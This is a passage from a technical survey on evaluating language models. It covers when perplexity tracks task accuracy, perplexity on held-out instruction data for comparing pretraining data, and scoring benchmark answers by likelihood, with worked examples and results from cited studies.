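A wrong answer can also have low perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem that, in transformers with common types of position encoding, changing a small enough fraction of a long input barely changes the output probabilities.

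Suppose a model confidently and correctly copies a string of 1,000 zeros. Changing the last zero to a one alters so little of the input that the model's probabilities stay almost the same, so it still writes 1,000 zeros and gets the last digit wrong. If it gives each zero a probability of 0.999, the 999 correct digits contribute 0.001 nats each and the wrong one contributes 6.9. The average loss is only 0.008 nats, a perplexity of 1.008. As the string gets longer and the model more certain, the average loss approaches zero even though the copy is still wrong.

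The proof shows that such inputs must exist for a model that can copy arbitrarily long strings with this confidence, but not how common they are. Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small transformer and a noisier version of it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Exact match has the opposite problem, because a single wrong token means the whole answer counts as wrong. When every token in a long output matters, developers need to check complete answers as well as average loss.

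Confidence can mislead even when there is only one token to predict. Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens and gives its preferred one the same probability c each time. If it is right in a share a of cases, its loss is:

loss = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Here are four such models:

| Model | Confidence (c) | Accuracy (a) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.714 | 2.04 |
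| B | 90% | 70% | 0.765 | 2.15 |
| C | 60% | 80% | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| D | 80% | 75% | 0.570 | 1.77 |

Model A is right only half the time and model B is right 70% of the time, but A has lower perplexity because B gives the correct token a probability of only 10% whenever B is wrong. Model C is more accurate than model D but has higher perplexity, because C gives its top predictions too little probability.

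An equal-perplexity curve shows the accuracy a model needs, at each level of confidence, to match another model's loss. If the new model has confidence c′, that accuracy is:

required accuracy = (old loss + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln(c′))

A model with 90% confidence needs an accuracy of 72.3% to match A's loss, and model B falls just short of that. A model with 80% confidence needs an accuracy of 73.4% to match C's loss, so model D has a lower loss than C even though its accuracy is 5 points lower.

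This is appropriate if users rely on the probabilities, since a model that is wrong 30% of the time shouldn't be 90% confident. It is a problem when users see only the preferred answer. In that case, a developer can use separate data to adjust each model's confidence before comparing losses, without changing which answers it prefers. If each model's confidence equalled its accuracy, the losses would be 0.693 for A, 0.611 for B, 0.500 for C and 0.562 for D, which would rank the models in the same order as their accuracies. Real models vary in confidence from token to token, so one adjustment corrects only part of the problem.

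Confidence is most likely to be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd number of ones. Across its checkpoints, log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on new strings of similar length. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was 0.31, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. These checkpoints came from one small model on one artificial task, but it is easy to test other models the same way, by comparing them on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately and checking how confident they are in the answers they get wrong.

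### Benchmarks that perplexity tracks poorly

Sometimes perplexity correctly shows that a model has become worse at predicting text, but the change hardly affects a particular test. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families after compressing them by simplifying their weight matrices. The strength of the correlation between perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy depended on the benchmark:

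| Benchmark | Correlation | How the evaluator scores an answer |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.77 | Probability of the full text |
| PIQA | 0.75 | Probability of the full text |
| ARC-Easy | 0.68 | Probability of the full text |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.62 | Probability of the full text |
| WinoGrande (deciding what a pronoun refers to) | 0.45 | Probability of the full text |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | Probability of a single token |

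When the correlation between perplexity and accuracy is 0.77, perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variation in accuracy, but at 0.20 it accounts for only 4%. Perplexity can rise without changing accuracy. For example, if compression halves the probability of every answer option, the model still chooses the same answer.

Xu gives three reasons for the differences between benchmarks. Some benchmarks score a full text by adding up many token probabilities, as perplexity does, whereas BoolQ depends on a single token. WinoGrande's developers removed questions that a model could answer from superficial word patterns, which weakens the link with fluent text. On tasks that require facts or logic, a wrong answer can be as fluent as the right one.

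These explanations are plausible, but six benchmarks are too few to separate them. HellaSwag's developers also selected wrong endings that were hard for models to detect, yet its correlation is the highest. BoolQ is also noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. A developer could test the first explanation by scoring the same questions both by full text and by a single letter. Xu recommends measuring accuracy directly on benchmarks with a weak correlation, or fitting a separate prediction for each one.

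### Training every model on the task before testing it

The main reply to these cases is that the benchmark may be misleading instead of the perplexity. Models are trained on different amounts of material similar to each test, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more of it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes training every model on the same relevant material before testing it.

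They fine-tuned 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training questions. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then tested the resulting 1,464 models on questions kept out of the fine-tuning.

To compare these results with perplexity, they collected text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv that was newer than any of the models. They measured bits per byte on it, both for the original models and after fine-tuning on other documents from the same source. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's tau:

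| Rankings compared | Original models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark with another | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity on one source with one benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average perplexity with average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

If there are no ties, a rise in tau from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks agree on which model is better for 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of short factual answers, the average tau with other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Fine-tuning also teaches every model the answer format, which may explain part of the improvement.

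The ranking of base models by perplexity before fine-tuning also agreed well with their ranking by task results afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78, so a developer could have ranked most of these models without fine-tuning them. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, the average tau was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity on such text is no longer a fair comparison.

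This approach measures how well a model could perform after the same preparation as other models, rather than how well it performs now. That is useful to a developer choosing a base model to adapt. Someone who wants to use a model as it is needs to know its current performance, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping direct tests for that purpose. In the FACTOR comparison, for example, OPT-66B was more accurate than GPT-J-6B without further training. Fine-tuning both might change the gap, but GPT-J-6B would still be less accurate for someone using the models without fine-tuning.

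The method takes more compute than direct testing, although fewer benchmarks may be enough if their results agree. It also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to fine-tuning, which some commercial providers restrict. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Excluding them may have made the remaining benchmarks look more consistent than a typical set.

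The high agreement also depends on how different the models are. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning a single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in their scores. That factor rises with pretraining compute, so much of the agreement may come from easy comparisons between small and large models. Zeng and colleagues also compared models after task-specific fine-tuning, but their 50 variants were all the same size, and the variant with lower ordinary perplexity did better less than 40% of the time. Fine-tuning models in the same way makes comparisons between families fairer, but perplexity may still fail to separate two similar candidates, so a developer choosing between them still has to fine-tune and test both.

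## Measuring perplexity on held-out instruction data

Perplexity is a better guide to task accuracy when the text resembles the tasks, so a developer can measure it on text that consists of tasks. Instruction data pairs prompts with good answers, and developers normally use it for instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to do what a prompt asks. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) proposed using it instead as held-out text to compare base models that have had no instruction tuning.

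Perplexity on held-out instruction data is meant as a middle ground between accuracy, which is noisy and changes in steps, and perplexity on generic text, which may have little to do with the tasks. One version uses a sample of the data behind OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's OPT models. This data covers more than 1,500 language tasks, such as rounding a list of integers, translating a sentence into Italian and deciding whether a remark is advice. The calculation is the same as for any other held-out text.

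### The original evidence

Tirumala and colleagues used this measure to test D4, a method for choosing which web pages to train on. A small language model turns each page into a vector, so that similar pages lie close together. D4 removes near-duplicate pages, sorts the rest into clusters and drops the pages nearest the centre of each cluster, which are the most typical. Many of the densest clusters consist of pages made from a template, such as hotel-booking pages that differ only in the hotel's name and address.

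The main experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 40 billion tokens. One comparison asked whether 20 billion well-chosen tokens, used twice, could replace 40 billion random ones. The table gives the mean perplexity over three seeds, plus or minus one standard error:

| Training data | Instruction data | Average of 12 non-web texts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion random tokens, used once | 14.19 ± 0.003 | 16.27 ± 0.012 |
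| 20 billion random tokens, used twice | 14.37 ± 0.015 | 16.39 ± 0.011 |
| 20 billion tokens chosen by D4, used twice | 13.85 ± 0.016 | 16.10 ± 0.024 |

D4's perplexity on instruction data is 0.34 lower than the first row's, or 0.024 nats of loss. The standard error of this gap is √(0.003² + 0.016²) = 0.016, so the gap is about 21 standard errors. The gap on the non-web texts is about six standard errors, but it isn't separate evidence, because two of the 12 texts are the instruction data itself and a version of it without the answers.

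Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard error. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate, and the difference between 0.003 and 0.016 may be due to chance. With so few runs, a gap has to reach about 4 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. The D4 gap is well above that threshold, and it would still be more than three standard errors if both true standard errors were six times the estimates.

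D4 lowers instruction-data perplexity, but the evidence that lower instruction-data perplexity means higher accuracy is weaker. Tirumala and colleagues plotted the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which differed only in data selection and seed, against their average accuracy on 16 tasks, including ARC and HellaSwag. Models with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied so much that the researchers found it hard to identify clear trends. Results on individual tasks varied even more. At 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a single D4 run finished with average accuracy about 2% higher than a single run on random data, and reached the same perplexity in about 20% fewer training steps.

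Predicting the prompts well also lowers a model's perplexity, because Tirumala and colleagues scored prompt and answer together. One of their examples has about 100 words of instructions and input, followed by the answer "No". The correlation with accuracy could therefore come entirely from how well the models predict the prompts.

### Why web text ranked the models the other way

Perplexity on held-out web pages was slightly misleading in the same experiments, because models with lower web perplexity tended to have higher perplexity on instruction data and lower accuracy. Data selection made the models worse at predicting C4 and a held-out part of their own training corpus, even when it made them better at nearly everything else.

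To find out why, Tirumala and colleagues searched the training data for the nearest neighbours of each held-out document. Web documents had much closer neighbours than books, patents or subtitles, even when every held-out set was cut to 50 documents. On C4, the documents closest to the training data had the lowest perplexity under a model trained on randomly selected pages. Their perplexity also rose the most when D4 removed some of the training pages near them.

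An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose templated pages make up a tenth of the held-out web text:

| | Loss with random data | Loss with selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Templated pages (10% of tokens) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Other pages (90% of tokens) | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| Average | 2.71 | 2.74 |

The model trained on selected data predicts ordinary pages better, but its average loss is higher because it has seen fewer hotel-booking templates. Perplexity on an unfiltered web sample is lower for a model that has learned the web in its original proportions, duplicates included. A developer who removes duplicates from the training data should therefore expect this perplexity to rise. Removing near-duplicates from the held-out text as well would make the comparison fairer.

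The instruction data was less similar to the crawled pages, so removing some of those pages from the training data raised perplexity on it less than it raised web perplexity. Because this explanation depends on how the developer changed the training data, it is not a reason to distrust web perplexity when the training data stays the same.

### Choosing and weighting the tasks

The held-out tasks should match the model's intended use. In *LIMIT* (2023), models fine-tuned on one kind of instruction data did better on traditional benchmarks, while models fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples, did better when GPT-4 judged open-ended answers. Since models learn different things from the two kinds of data, perplexity on one may be a poor guide to performance on the other, and a developer who cares about both should report perplexity on each separately.

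Having more tasks also makes the average more reliable. Suppose the difference in loss between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. With 30 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 0.018 nats, almost as large as D4's advantage of 0.024. With 1,500 tasks, the standard error is 0.003. Extra examples of the same task can't replace extra tasks, because they don't reduce the variation between tasks.

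Public collections are rarely balanced. According to *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), mathematics makes up about half of the widely used collection released with *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The other five areas in that analysis are general chat, knowledge recall, code, precise instructions and safety. Suppose recipe A has a loss 0.04 nats lower than recipe B's on mathematics and 0.02 nats higher on each of the other five areas. A's average loss is then 0.01 nats lower than B's in a sample that keeps the collection's proportions, but 0.01 nats higher if all six areas count equally. Neither weighting is correct in general, so the developer should fix the weights before seeing the results and publish the loss for each area.

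### Scoring the answers separately from the prompts

Long prompts can swamp short answers. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and its answer has two:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per prompt token | 2.00 nats | 1.98 nats |
| Loss per answer token | 1.50 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Total loss | 403.0 nats | 400.6 nats |
| Perplexity of prompt and answer together | 7.35 | 7.27 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 5.0% | 1.0% |

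Model B has the lower perplexity, although model A gives the correct answer five times the probability that B does. B's advantage of 0.02 nats per prompt token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens, and A would have to make the answer about 55 times as probable as B does to cancel it.

The solution is to give the model the prompt but count only the answer tokens:

answer loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(yⱼ | prompt, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

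where y₁ to yɴ are the tokens of the answer. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses this quantity as a measure of how well a model follows instructions. Applied to the questions of a benchmark, it becomes a score for the benchmark's correct answers.

Prompt loss can still be worth reporting alongside answer loss, since predicting a well-written problem takes some knowledge of the subject. Developers who combine the two should state the weight they give each. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compares training with different weights for prompt and answer tokens on LIMA, Alpaca and Tülu 2, three instruction sets with different prompt and answer lengths. If a developer pooled all tokens, answers would count for more in one of these sets than in another.

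Answer-only scoring also has problems. Long answers can outweigh short ones, so it is better to compute the loss for each task before averaging across tasks. The answers also contain filler, and *T-SHIRT* (2025) classifies more than 20% of the answer tokens in existing instruction sets as uninformative. In open-ended tasks, the reference answer is only one of many good ones, so a model may have a high loss because it would have phrased the answer differently.

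### Format, overlap and units

Tirumala and colleagues' examples use several labels for the answer, including "Output:" and "Answer:". Plain labels like these are safer than the special markers of a chat format, which a base model hasn't learned. Every model should receive exactly the same text. Scoring a few hundred examples in two or three formats shows how much the ranking depends on the labels.

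Instruction sets often reuse public datasets that may also be in a pretraining corpus. A developer should search the training data for exact copies and close paraphrases of both prompts and answers, then remove the matching examples from the held-out set. When the models have different corpora, the developer should remove any example that appears in any of them. This check is more important when the training data has been filtered for quality, because filters can favor documents that contain leaked questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested how four filters ranked benchmark questions that had leaked into web data. The filter behind the DCLM corpus ranked them so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training data.

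Perplexity was sufficient for the D4 experiments because all the models shared a tokenizer. For other comparisons, bits per byte (BPB) is safer. If only the answer is scored, the denominator should include only the answer's bytes. For short answers, counting even one more byte can change BPB considerably. If the answer "No" has a loss of 3 nats, its BPB is 2.16 when the evaluator counts two bytes and 1.44 when the evaluator also counts the space before it. The evaluator can either include or exclude the marker that ends the answer, as long as the choice is the same for every model.

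### Later tests with other task texts

In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with benchmark questions instead of an instruction set. They trained models with 510 million parameters on different mixtures of SlimPajama's seven parts. They measured loss on prompts and correct answers from two sets of science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA, and a reading test, MultiRC, again scoring prompt and answer as one text. They measured accuracy on ten other tasks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, so a model couldn't do well just by being familiar with the validation questions.

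The rank correlation between lower loss on the task text and higher average accuracy was 0.84. For average loss on SlimPajama's own seven parts, it was only 0.28, and lower loss on GitHub code and on scientific papers went with lower accuracy. But loss on C4 and CommonCrawl, both web text, tracked accuracy nearly as well as loss on the task text did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.74. So the reversal in the D4 experiments didn't recur, probably because these mixtures changed how much web text each model saw without thinning out the typical pages.

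Loss on ARC-Challenge text had a correlation of 0.45 with accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but 0.85 with average accuracy on the ten other tasks. For models this small, ARC-Challenge accuracy is probably too noisy to show the relation that is clear in the average.

Belenki and colleagues then trained eight models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The mixtures came from simple rules, from earlier methods (DoGE, DoReMi and DML) and from their own method with three different targets:

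| Mixture | Perplexity on SlimPajama's parts | Perplexity on task text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for low loss on task text | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2% |
| Chosen for low loss on both | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3% |
| SlimPajama's original proportions | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0% |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 22.32 | 36.4% |
| DoGE | 8.07 | 22.56 | 35.4% |
| DML | 8.48 | 22.69 | 35.3% |
| Equal proportions | 8.08 | 22.86 | 35.9% |
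| Chosen for low loss on SlimPajama's parts | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2% |

Perplexity on task text puts 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the right order. Perplexity on SlimPajama's parts gets only 5 right, so it ranks the models almost backwards. The pattern holds when the two mixtures chosen with the help of task text are left out. Perplexity on task text then orders 13 of the remaining 15 pairs correctly, and perplexity on SlimPajama's parts orders 4.

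Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, used a real instruction set, OpenHermes, which consists of about 240,000 examples generated by GPT-4. They fitted a formula that predicts loss from the training mixture, using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They then trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, one of them on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes:

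| Mixture | CORE (a broad set of tasks) | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted OpenHermes loss | 58% | 37% | 67% | 40% | 72% |
| Lowest predicted average loss on the training domains | 56% | 32% | 60% | 40% | 72% |
| Equal proportions | 53% | 30% | 46% | 40% | 70% |
| Original proportions | 52% | 25% | 51% | 43% | 71% |

The OpenHermes mixture gave the best overall result, as expected from the proposal, but nearly all of its gain over the second row on individual benchmarks is on MMLU and BoolQ. On the other six benchmarks that Shukor and colleagues report, the two models are within a point of each other. The BoolQ gain may only reflect a change in how often the model answers "yes", and part of the MMLU gain may come from better use of the answer format, which the model could learn from text full of questions and answers.

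These two tests cover larger models and new task texts, but both used SlimPajama, so they provide little evidence about other corpora. None of the comparisons, including the original, went beyond about 7 billion parameters or 150 billion tokens.

### A case in which the relation broke down

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, found a conflict when they filtered web pages for quality. They trained a classifier to distinguish a small high-quality set from ordinary web pages, then trained 350-million-parameter models on the pages that looked most like the high-quality set. One of the high-quality sets was OpenOrca, a collection of instruction data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another combined OpenHermes with ELI5, which contains explanations from Reddit.

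As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, while loss on the high-quality set fell at first and then rose. Models trained with the strictest OpenOrca filters predicted OpenOrca worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did, but their ARC-Easy accuracy was higher. A developer who chose the filter by its OpenOrca loss would have picked one too lenient to maximize ARC-Easy accuracy.

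The classifier causes this by ranking each kind of page by how common it is in the high-quality set divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose casual explanations make up 8% of the instruction data and 4% of the web, while exam-style questions make up 2% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 20. A strict filter keeps the exam questions and drops the explanations, even though explanations are four times as common in the instruction data. The model gets better at exam questions and worse at explanations, so its accuracy on a benchmark of exam questions can rise while its average loss on the instruction data also rises.

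Nait Saada and colleagues checked this on another of their high-quality sets, a collection of scientific blogs and papers. They divided it into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The top-scoring part was also the closest to ARC-Easy in content.

They then tried a method that selects web pages to match the high-quality set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the target, this method produced lower OpenOrca loss than the classifier, but also lower accuracy. When the target was ARC-Easy's own text, lower loss came with higher accuracy. A later version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that training on the filtered pages can work better than training directly on the high-quality data.

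Most of these results concern one benchmark and small models, but they affect the common practice of using instruction-data perplexity to choose how strictly to filter. A breakdown by task would show the conflict, and the developer would then have to decide which tasks matter.

Choosing data to minimise the loss on a single held-out text can also fit the mixture too closely to that text. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes this problem in automatic methods. One of them, RegMix, gave 87% of the weight to web pages and 2% to Wikipedia, whereas the paper's own method gave 59% and 31%. Average accuracy differed little in this comparison, at 48.2% for RegMix and 48.5% for the paper's method. Testing on a second instruction set, kept out of the optimisation, would show whether an improvement extends beyond the first.

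### Models that have already seen instructions

When Tirumala and colleagues made their proposal, they trained on ordinary web pages. Pretraining data now often includes instruction-style text, and a model trained on a lot of it can have low perplexity on instruction data because it has learned the format.

Some of this text enters the training data through filtering. For example, the developers of DCLM, a web corpus, trained their quality filter on instruction and question-and-answer data (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). That data came from OpenHermes and ELI5, according to Nait Saada and colleagues. Perplexity on OpenHermes is therefore a partly circular test of a model trained on DCLM, because the filter selected pages for their resemblance to OpenHermes.

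Developers also add instruction data directly. The open Marin project trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on DCLM for the first 3.7 trillion tokens. It then switched to a higher-quality mixture, including synthetic mathematics and the FLAN instruction collection, until the total reached 4.8 trillion tokens, according to Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v2 ("groovy-parrot")*. NVIDIA's page for the model also lists versions of GSM8K and MetaMath, another set of mathematics problems, among the training data.

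In another log from the project, *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*, the developers tracked loss on held-out Tülu data as they lowered the learning rate. The held-out loss fell for most of the run and then began to rise along with the training loss, which showed them that something was wrong. After fine-tuning, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, had improved but was still poor. As long as the training mixture stays the same, familiarity with the format matters much less for this kind of monitoring than for a comparison with a model that has never seen FLAN.

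The effect could easily be larger than the differences developers want to measure. Suppose an example has 200 tokens, of which 20 are labels and stock phrases such as "In this task, you are given". If a model trained on instructions has a loss of 0.2 nats on each of those 20 tokens and another model has a loss of 1.0, those tokens alone create a difference of 0.08 nats in average loss over the example. The two models could be equally good at the tasks and still show this difference, which is more than three times D4's advantage.

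Several checks can help explain why one model has lower perplexity than another on instruction data. Scoring only the answers keeps the prompt's stock phrases out of the measurement. Rewriting a sample of prompts in an unfamiliar layout shows whether the advantage depends on their original form. A developer can also compare the answer's perplexity with and without the prompt to see how much the prompt helps each model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* uses the ratio of the two to find examples in which the instruction helps little. If one model predicts the answers better than another even when neither sees the prompt, part of its advantage comes from familiarity with the style of the answers, or from having seen them in training.

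The most thorough check is to fine-tune every model briefly on the same instruction data and measure BPB on held-out examples, as Zhang and colleagues did with ordinary documents. This loses the original proposal's main convenience, which is that it needs no training, so it makes most sense for a final choice between a few candidates with different pretraining data.

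## Scoring a benchmark's correct answers by their likelihood

Instruction data works best when it resembles the tasks a developer cares about, and the closest match to a benchmark is its own questions and answers. A developer can give a model each question and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer, instead of checking whether the model chooses or writes that answer. Like perplexity, this measure has no threshold, so it can show differences between models that are too weak to answer correctly.

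### Six scores for one question

Here are invented cloze-scoring results for two models on the ARC question about what the Earth's core mostly consists of:

| Option | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "iron" (correct) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| "magma" | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "basalt" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "quartz" | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Gold-answer BPB is the bits per byte of the correct answer, given the question:

gold-answer BPB = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / bytes in the correct answer

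Model A gives "iron" a probability of 0.08, which corresponds to 3.64 bits. Dividing by the word's four bytes gives 0.91 BPB. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its questions. Lower is better for BPB, and higher is better for the other scores in this table:

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-answer BPB | See above | 0.91 | 0.76 | All the wrong options |
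| Correct probability | Probability of the correct option | 0.08 | 0.12 | All the wrong options |
| Total probability | Sum over all options | 0.16 | 0.30 | Which option is correct |
| Normalised probability | Correct probability / total probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | How probable the options are altogether |
| Margin | Correct probability − best wrong option | 0.02 | −0.03 | The other wrong options |
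| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option is the most probable | 1 | 0 | The size of the lead |

Model B gives more probability than model A to words that fit the question, including "iron", but it gives "magma" more probability than "iron". Gold-answer BPB, correct probability and total probability all favour B because they don't penalise it for giving a wrong option more probability than the correct one. Normalised probability, margin and accuracy favour A.

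Gold-answer BPB and correct probability rank models the same way on a single question but can rank them differently on a benchmark, because BPB averages logarithms. Suppose one model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, and another gives them 30% and 1%. The first has the higher average probability (25% against 15.5%), but if both answers are four bytes long, the second has the better, lower BPB (1.05 against 1.37). In BPB, an increase from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as an increase from 10% to 100%. This makes BPB sensitive to early progress on hard questions, though the model may still be far from answering them correctly.

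On tasks without listed options, such as writing a program, the evaluator can still compute BPB for a reference answer. But a model that would name a variable "total" has a higher BPB if the reference program uses "s", even though either name would pass a test that runs the program.

### Which scores pick the right training data

Magnusson and colleagues compared these scores, except BPB, in the DataDecide experiments. They used each score from small models to predict which of the 25 corpora would give a 1-billion-parameter model the highest accuracy on each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter.

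At most of the small model sizes, correct probability and total probability were at least as good as any other score. They clearly helped on five of the ten benchmarks, and on the others all the scores did about equally well. With either one, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag using 0.01% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. Ranking the 150-million-parameter models by their average accuracy gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, but used about 2% of the 1-billion-parameter run's compute.

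Total probability works even though it doesn't depend on which option is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much a model has learned about the subject, because even the wrong options on a science test are usually scientific terms. At this scale, a good score may mean only that the corpus contains a lot of relevant text. Such a score can be enough to choose between corpora, but it isn't evidence that a small model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

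The advantage disappeared as the small models approached the target's size. Above about a tenth of the target's compute, or somewhat more than 300 million parameters, accuracy, normalised probability and margin tended to do better. Correct and total probability did no better on some benchmarks as the models grew, and sometimes did worse. The right point for a developer to switch scores therefore depends on the benchmark.

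The researchers also tested coding and mathematics tasks that were too hard for their small models. On the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' accuracy predicted the best corpus no better than chance, but their correct probability was right about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, neither score did much better than chance. When the researchers ranked the 1-billion-parameter models by correct probability too, the small models' decision accuracy on mathematics rose above 80%.

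The mathematics result has two possible explanations. The 1-billion-parameter models may solve so few problems that their accuracy ranking is mostly noise. In that case, their likelihood scores could still predict the accuracy of much larger models. Or the probability of a reference solution may depend on things that don't help a model solve problems. Testing the same corpora on larger models would help decide between the two.

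Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing corpora by fitting a scaling law to models of several sizes for each corpus. For the same compute, none was more accurate than simply ranking the models at one small size.

### BPB compared with accuracy on 30 benchmarks

Heineman and colleagues used the same 25 corpora to compare gold-answer BPB with each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests. The table gives some of the results, with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at 1 billion parameters and decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion:

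| Benchmark | SNR, usual score | SNR, BPB | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
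| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.6 | 2.5 | 65% | 55% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The largest gains were on coding and mathematics, where small models score close to zero on the usual metric. Decision accuracy did not improve on PIQA, CommonsenseQA or BIG-Bench Hard. On CommonsenseQA, it fell slightly even though the SNR rose almost eightfold, because the models' ranking changed as they grew.

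Decision accuracy here compares the same score at both sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that the small models' BPB predicted the large models' BPB, not which large model would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues did test whether likelihood predicted problem-solving on the same corpora, and it barely beat chance on mathematics. Their results support BPB more strongly for coding, where a similar likelihood score did predict the large models' success rates.

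Heineman and colleagues also used smaller models to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Using BPB lowered the relative error on 73% of the benchmarks. On MBPP, for example, the error fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. But it rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear in the passage, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions.

Part of the reason is that relative error exaggerates mistakes when the true value is small. In a second set of forecasts, the error was 0.050 BPB on SQuAD and 0.062 on CommonsenseQA. But the 13-billion-parameter model's actual BPB was about 0.15 on SQuAD and 0.71 on CommonsenseQA, so the relative error was 32% on SQuAD and 9% on CommonsenseQA. For the same reason, a 1% error in BPB isn't necessarily better than a 4% error in accuracy. To compare them, the developer has to know how much accuracy changes when BPB changes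 by 1%.

BPB was also less helpful for averages over many benchmarks. The table gives decision accuracy for the average of all 30, using models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion:

| Score | Final checkpoints only | Average of the last five checkpoints at both sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score | 62% | 77% |
| BPB | 69% | 71% |

BPB did better with single checkpoints, but the usual scores did better after averaging. One possible reason is that BPB varies greatly from benchmark to benchmark. The 13-billion-parameter model had a BPB of about 4.4 on the reading test DROP and 0.15 on SQuAD, so the same percentage change affects a plain average almost 30 times as much on DROP as on SQuAD. BPB on DROP also ranked the corpora correctly only 57% of the time. A developer can reduce this imbalance by putting the scores on a common scale before averaging, for example by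 dividing each benchmark's BPB by that of a reference model.

### Two recent uses

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes two test suites for different stages of development. The developers used Base Easy, which measures gold-answer BPB, for experiments with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. For larger models they used Base Main, which reports accuracy and similar scores. Base Easy takes its questions from the Base Main tasks that have a correct label or a human-written answer.

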